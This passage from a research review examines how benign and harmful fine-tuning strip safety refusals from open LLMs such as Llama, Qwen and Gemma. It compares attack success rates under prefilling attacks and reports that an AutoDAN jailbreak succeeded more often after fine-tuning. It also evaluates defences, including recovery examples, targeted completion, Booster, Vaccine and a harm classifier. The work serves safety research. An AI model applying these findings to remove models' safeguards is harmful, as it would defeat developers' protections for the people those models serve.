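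Bach and colleagues found a similar benefit with other benign data. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on Dolly using LoRA and measured harmful responses to AdvBench. The rate was 21.4% for the original model and 4.4% for one trained on recovery examples. Their own method, targeted completion, also gave 4.4%. In newer models, it reduced the damage by roughly half:

| Model | Original, after Dolly | With targeted completion, after Dolly |
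|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.7% |

### Benign training can remove late refusals

Qi, Panda and colleagues measured these rates on ordinary requests, without prefilling the response. A model that opens with a refusal will usually pass such a test, even if it can no longer refuse after a harmful start. The low ASR after fine-tuning on SAMSum therefore doesn't show that the deeper refusals survived.

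Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested late refusals directly. They took versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B already trained with recovery examples and fine-tuned them further on either Alpaca or harmful answers. At several points during this fine-tuning, they prefilled responses with the start of a long harmful answer and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

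With 100 harmful tokens prefilled, the deepened Gemma refused about 90% of the time before fine-tuning. After just 50 LoRA updates on Alpaca at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it refused about 10% of the time. In the *Safety Offset Learning* experiments described earlier, LoRA training on Alpaca at ten times that rate hardly affected how three other models responded to ordinary harmful requests. Refusals late in a response may therefore be much easier to lose than refusals at the start, although nobody has shown this by testing both in the same run.

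A prefill of 100 tokens is also a demanding test, because the recovery method uses harmful starts of at most about that length. With a 500-token prefill, the deepened Gemma refused only 47% to 61% of the time even before fine-tuning, depending on the set of requests, and the original Gemma almost never refused. A shorter prefill might have shown a slower decline.

### What the harmful result implies about later tokens

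The deepened model offers a way to test whether harmful fine-tuning changes only the opening tokens. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before harmful fine-tuning, the deepened model nearly always recovered from a harmful start. At most 4.5% of its responses were harmful with 5 to 40 tokens prefilled.
2. If fine-tuning had changed only the opening tokens, the model would still recover from a harmful start about as often.
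3. After fine-tuning, 55.2% of its responses were harmful.
4. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed later predictions as well.

Even if fine-tuning had made every response start harmfully but left the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, the ASR would be at most about 4.5%. The measured rate is 12 times as high. In terms of the earlier two-step example, the model must have become more likely both to start complying and to continue.

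Step 2 is the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that the fine-tuned model's own openings are like the prefilled ones, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model might not recover from openings in a different style. But a difference in style is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the deepened model was trained to recover from text much like what the attack would lead it to write. The harmful answers in its recovery examples came from a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Qi, Panda and colleagues had jailbroken by fine-tuning.

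The conclusion is well supported for the deepened model but harder to extend to the original one. In the original model, the later tokens of a harmful answer were already fairly probable, so training on harmful examples should have changed their probabilities little. The deepened model, however, had learned to switch to a refusal after almost any number of harmful tokens up to 100. Each further harmful token should therefore have been improbable, and improbable targets produce large gradients.

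The same 100 harmful examples would therefore change later predictions much more in the deepened model than in the original. The experiment shows that harmful fine-tuning can remove late refusals where they exist, but not that it changes later predictions as much in a model with few late refusals to lose. Kazdan and colleagues' imposed refusals are more direct evidence for ordinary aligned models.

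### Why the late refusals were so easy to lose

Large gradients at later tokens can explain the results with harmful data, but they don't explain why 50 updates on Alpaca removed most of Gemma's late refusals. Alpaca's answers are harmless, so a deepened model should be unlikely to refuse partway through one.

The model may have learned its late refusals from too few examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues used 256 recovery triplets, a tiny amount compared with the data behind the rest of the model's behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theory by Ji and colleagues in which fine-tuning undermines alignment in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, and the model returns towards its pre-training behaviour. If this is the explanation, late refusals should last longer when the model learns them from thousands of examples.

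The form of the examples could matter as well as their number. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues argue that teaching a model to switch abruptly to a refusal conflicts with ordinary instruction data, which teaches it to continue smoothly. If so, training on any coherent text could weaken the habit of switching, even if the text has nothing to do with safety. Lyu and colleagues similarly call deeper alignment "helpful but incomplete", because it doesn't directly target the model's tendency to continue harmful text.

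The Alpaca result fits both explanations. To test which is right, researchers could train one model on abrupt refusals and another on the same number of refusals with a natural transition, such as a sentence in which the model reconsiders its answer. If the abruptness is the cause, the second model should keep its late refusals through more fine-tuning.

A third explanation is that fine-tuning weakened refusal at the opening tokens, and the later predictions changed as a side effect. All positions share the same weights, so an update that makes "I cannot" less likely at the start could also make it less likely later.

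The results with constrained fine-tuning don't settle this. The constraint kept the deepened model's ASR at 5.2% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, but a model that still opens with a refusal rarely needs to refuse later in the response. A better test would prefill the constrained model's responses with harmful text and check whether it still goes on to refuse. The constraint barely restricts changes after the fifth token, so if the model did refuse, pressure on the opening tokens probably caused the loss in the unconstrained run.

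Per-token divergence could show how far into the response the attack changed the deepened model. Qi, Panda and colleagues plotted this model's divergence from the base model only before the attacks, and it is unclear whether anyone else has measured it afterwards. *SAVeR²* reports high divergence late in the response, but it also compares a safety-trained model with its base model, so the result can't show how much of the difference would survive an attack.

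The most useful profiles would compare the attacked model with both the deepened model and the base model on the same harmful answers. Neither comparison alone would identify the cause, so researchers would also need to vary the recovery data or protect particular tokens.

### More safety training doesn't reliably help

If thin learning were the main problem, a model with more safety training should withstand later fine-tuning better. Guo and colleagues compared three amounts of extra safety training in two models, then fine-tuned all of the models' weights on 100 benign examples. The table gives the resulting ASR on HEx-PHI.

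| Model and benign data | No extra safety training | 256 samples | About 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Before benign fine-tuning, the models with extra safety training had an attack success rate of zero, compared with 6% to 7% for the others. Yet after fine-tuning, the model with extra safety training on 256 samples was less safe than the one with no extra training in all four comparisons. Extra safety training on about 10,000 samples gave the lowest attack success rate in three of the four, but it was still close to 60% or higher.

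Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In a repeat of the Llama-3.1 experiment with randomly chosen Alpaca examples, the three rates were 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4%. They ranked in the same order as before, but individual rates changed by up to four points.

The method of safety training doesn't seem to explain the fragility either. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which brought its ASR to zero. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 67.0%.

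These results may not contradict the deepened Llama-2's ASR of 2.1% after SAMSum, because the experiment may not have involved deeper safety. The paper calls the smaller set "safety augmentation samples" and doesn't describe them further. There were 256 of them, the same as the number of triplets that Qi, Panda and colleagues used, but nothing shows that they were recovery examples. The larger set consisted of explicit refusals that GPT-4o wrote in response to harmful prompts.

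Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned with a higher learning rate than Qi, Panda and colleagues ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ compared with $2 \times 10^{-5}$) and smaller batches (20 examples compared with 64). Five passes over 100 examples make only 25 updates, compared with more than 600 on SAMSum. The learning rate summed over all updates was about a tenth as large for the shorter run, yet that run did far more damage. This fits the earlier evidence from warm-up that a few large steps can be worse than many small ones.

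The shorter run damaged general knowledge as well as safety. In Llama-3.1 without extra safety training, the MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training that does this much damage might also undo what a model learned from recovery examples. The data and the models also differed, so a fair comparison would fine-tune three versions of one model under the same settings: the original, one trained on extra ordinary refusals, and one trained on recovery examples.

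With LoRA, the damage was much smaller, but extra safety training still had no consistent effect. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rates for Llama-3.1 were 2.4% with no extra safety training, 24.5% with 256 samples and 11.0% with about 10,000. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5 were 4.5%, 0.1% and 2.5%.

### Preparing a model for harmful updates

Recovery examples teach a model what to do after a harmful start to a response, but don't prepare it for an attacker changing its weights. Other defences simulate that attack during safety training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined two of these defences.

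One of them, Booster, takes a trial step in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would follow. If $g_s$ is the gradient on safety data, $g_h$ the gradient on harmful data and $\tilde g_h$ the harmful gradient after the trial step, it trains the model with

$$g = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h)$$

The second term, scaled by the constant $\lambda$, moves the model towards weights at which a single step of harmful training has less effect. The other defence, Vaccine, shifts the model's internal activations in the direction that most increases the loss on safety data, and trains the model to refuse despite this shift.

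The team safety-trained Llama-2-7B with these methods and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of benign and harmful data. Booster on its own kept the highest refusal rate, at 50%. The combination refused less often, but its responses contained the least flagged content, with the lowest score on OpenAI's moderation system (0.315).

The evidence is very limited because the experiment used ten test prompts and one run for each setting, so a 50% refusal rate means five refusals. The experiment also didn't measure how far into a response the protection extends, so it can't show whether these methods would preserve late refusals. A natural next test would be to combine Booster with recovery examples, since training on harmful data would otherwise strongly discourage those refusals.

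### Restoring depth after fine-tuning

A developer could also repair a model after fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly and then applied targeted completion. This almost eliminated harmful responses to ordinary AdvBench requests:

| Model | After Dolly | After targeted completion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.4% | 0.3% |

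The result was much less favourable under prefilling, where the repaired model had an ASR of 44.5%, compared with 47.4% for the aligned model before fine-tuning. The repair seems to have returned the model's protection to roughly its original depth, which was shallow, although Bach and colleagues describe this as restoring deep alignment.

The paper doesn't name the model in this comparison. It was probably Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which the paper elsewhere reports an almost identical rate of 47.5% with four tokens prefilled. Applying targeted completion to that model without fine-tuning it first lowered its prefilling ASR to 14.8%, even with longer prefills. The method may therefore deepen safety less in a model that fine-tuning has already damaged.

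Three methods designed to preserve safety during fine-tuning did worse on the prefilling test, with harmful-response rates of 69.3% to 73.4%. One of them, SaLoRA, had kept Llama-3.1's rate on ordinary requests to 8.1%. Here too, a low rate on ordinary requests did little to predict how the model would respond after a harmful start.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tried to stop harmful responses without restoring the model's ability to refuse late in a response. Partway through a response, their method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple classifier uses the model's internal state at that marker to detect harm, and the response is stopped if it does. After 1,000 fine-tuning updates on Alpaca, the classifier still caught over 99% of responses that began with 100 prefilled harmful tokens. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% in Gemma-2-9B and nearly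 all in Llama-2-7B.

The fine-tuned model evidently still contained information about harm, even where it no longer acted on it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws the same distinction between recognising harm and refusing. But the classifier judges existing text, like a separate safety filter, so its success doesn't mean that the late refusals survived in some hidden form.

Benign fine-tuning can weaken the classifier as well. AutoDAN automatically searches for readable prompts that get past a model's refusals. It succeeded 2% of the time against the unmodified Gemma with this classifier, and 42% of the time after 200 updates on Alpaca.
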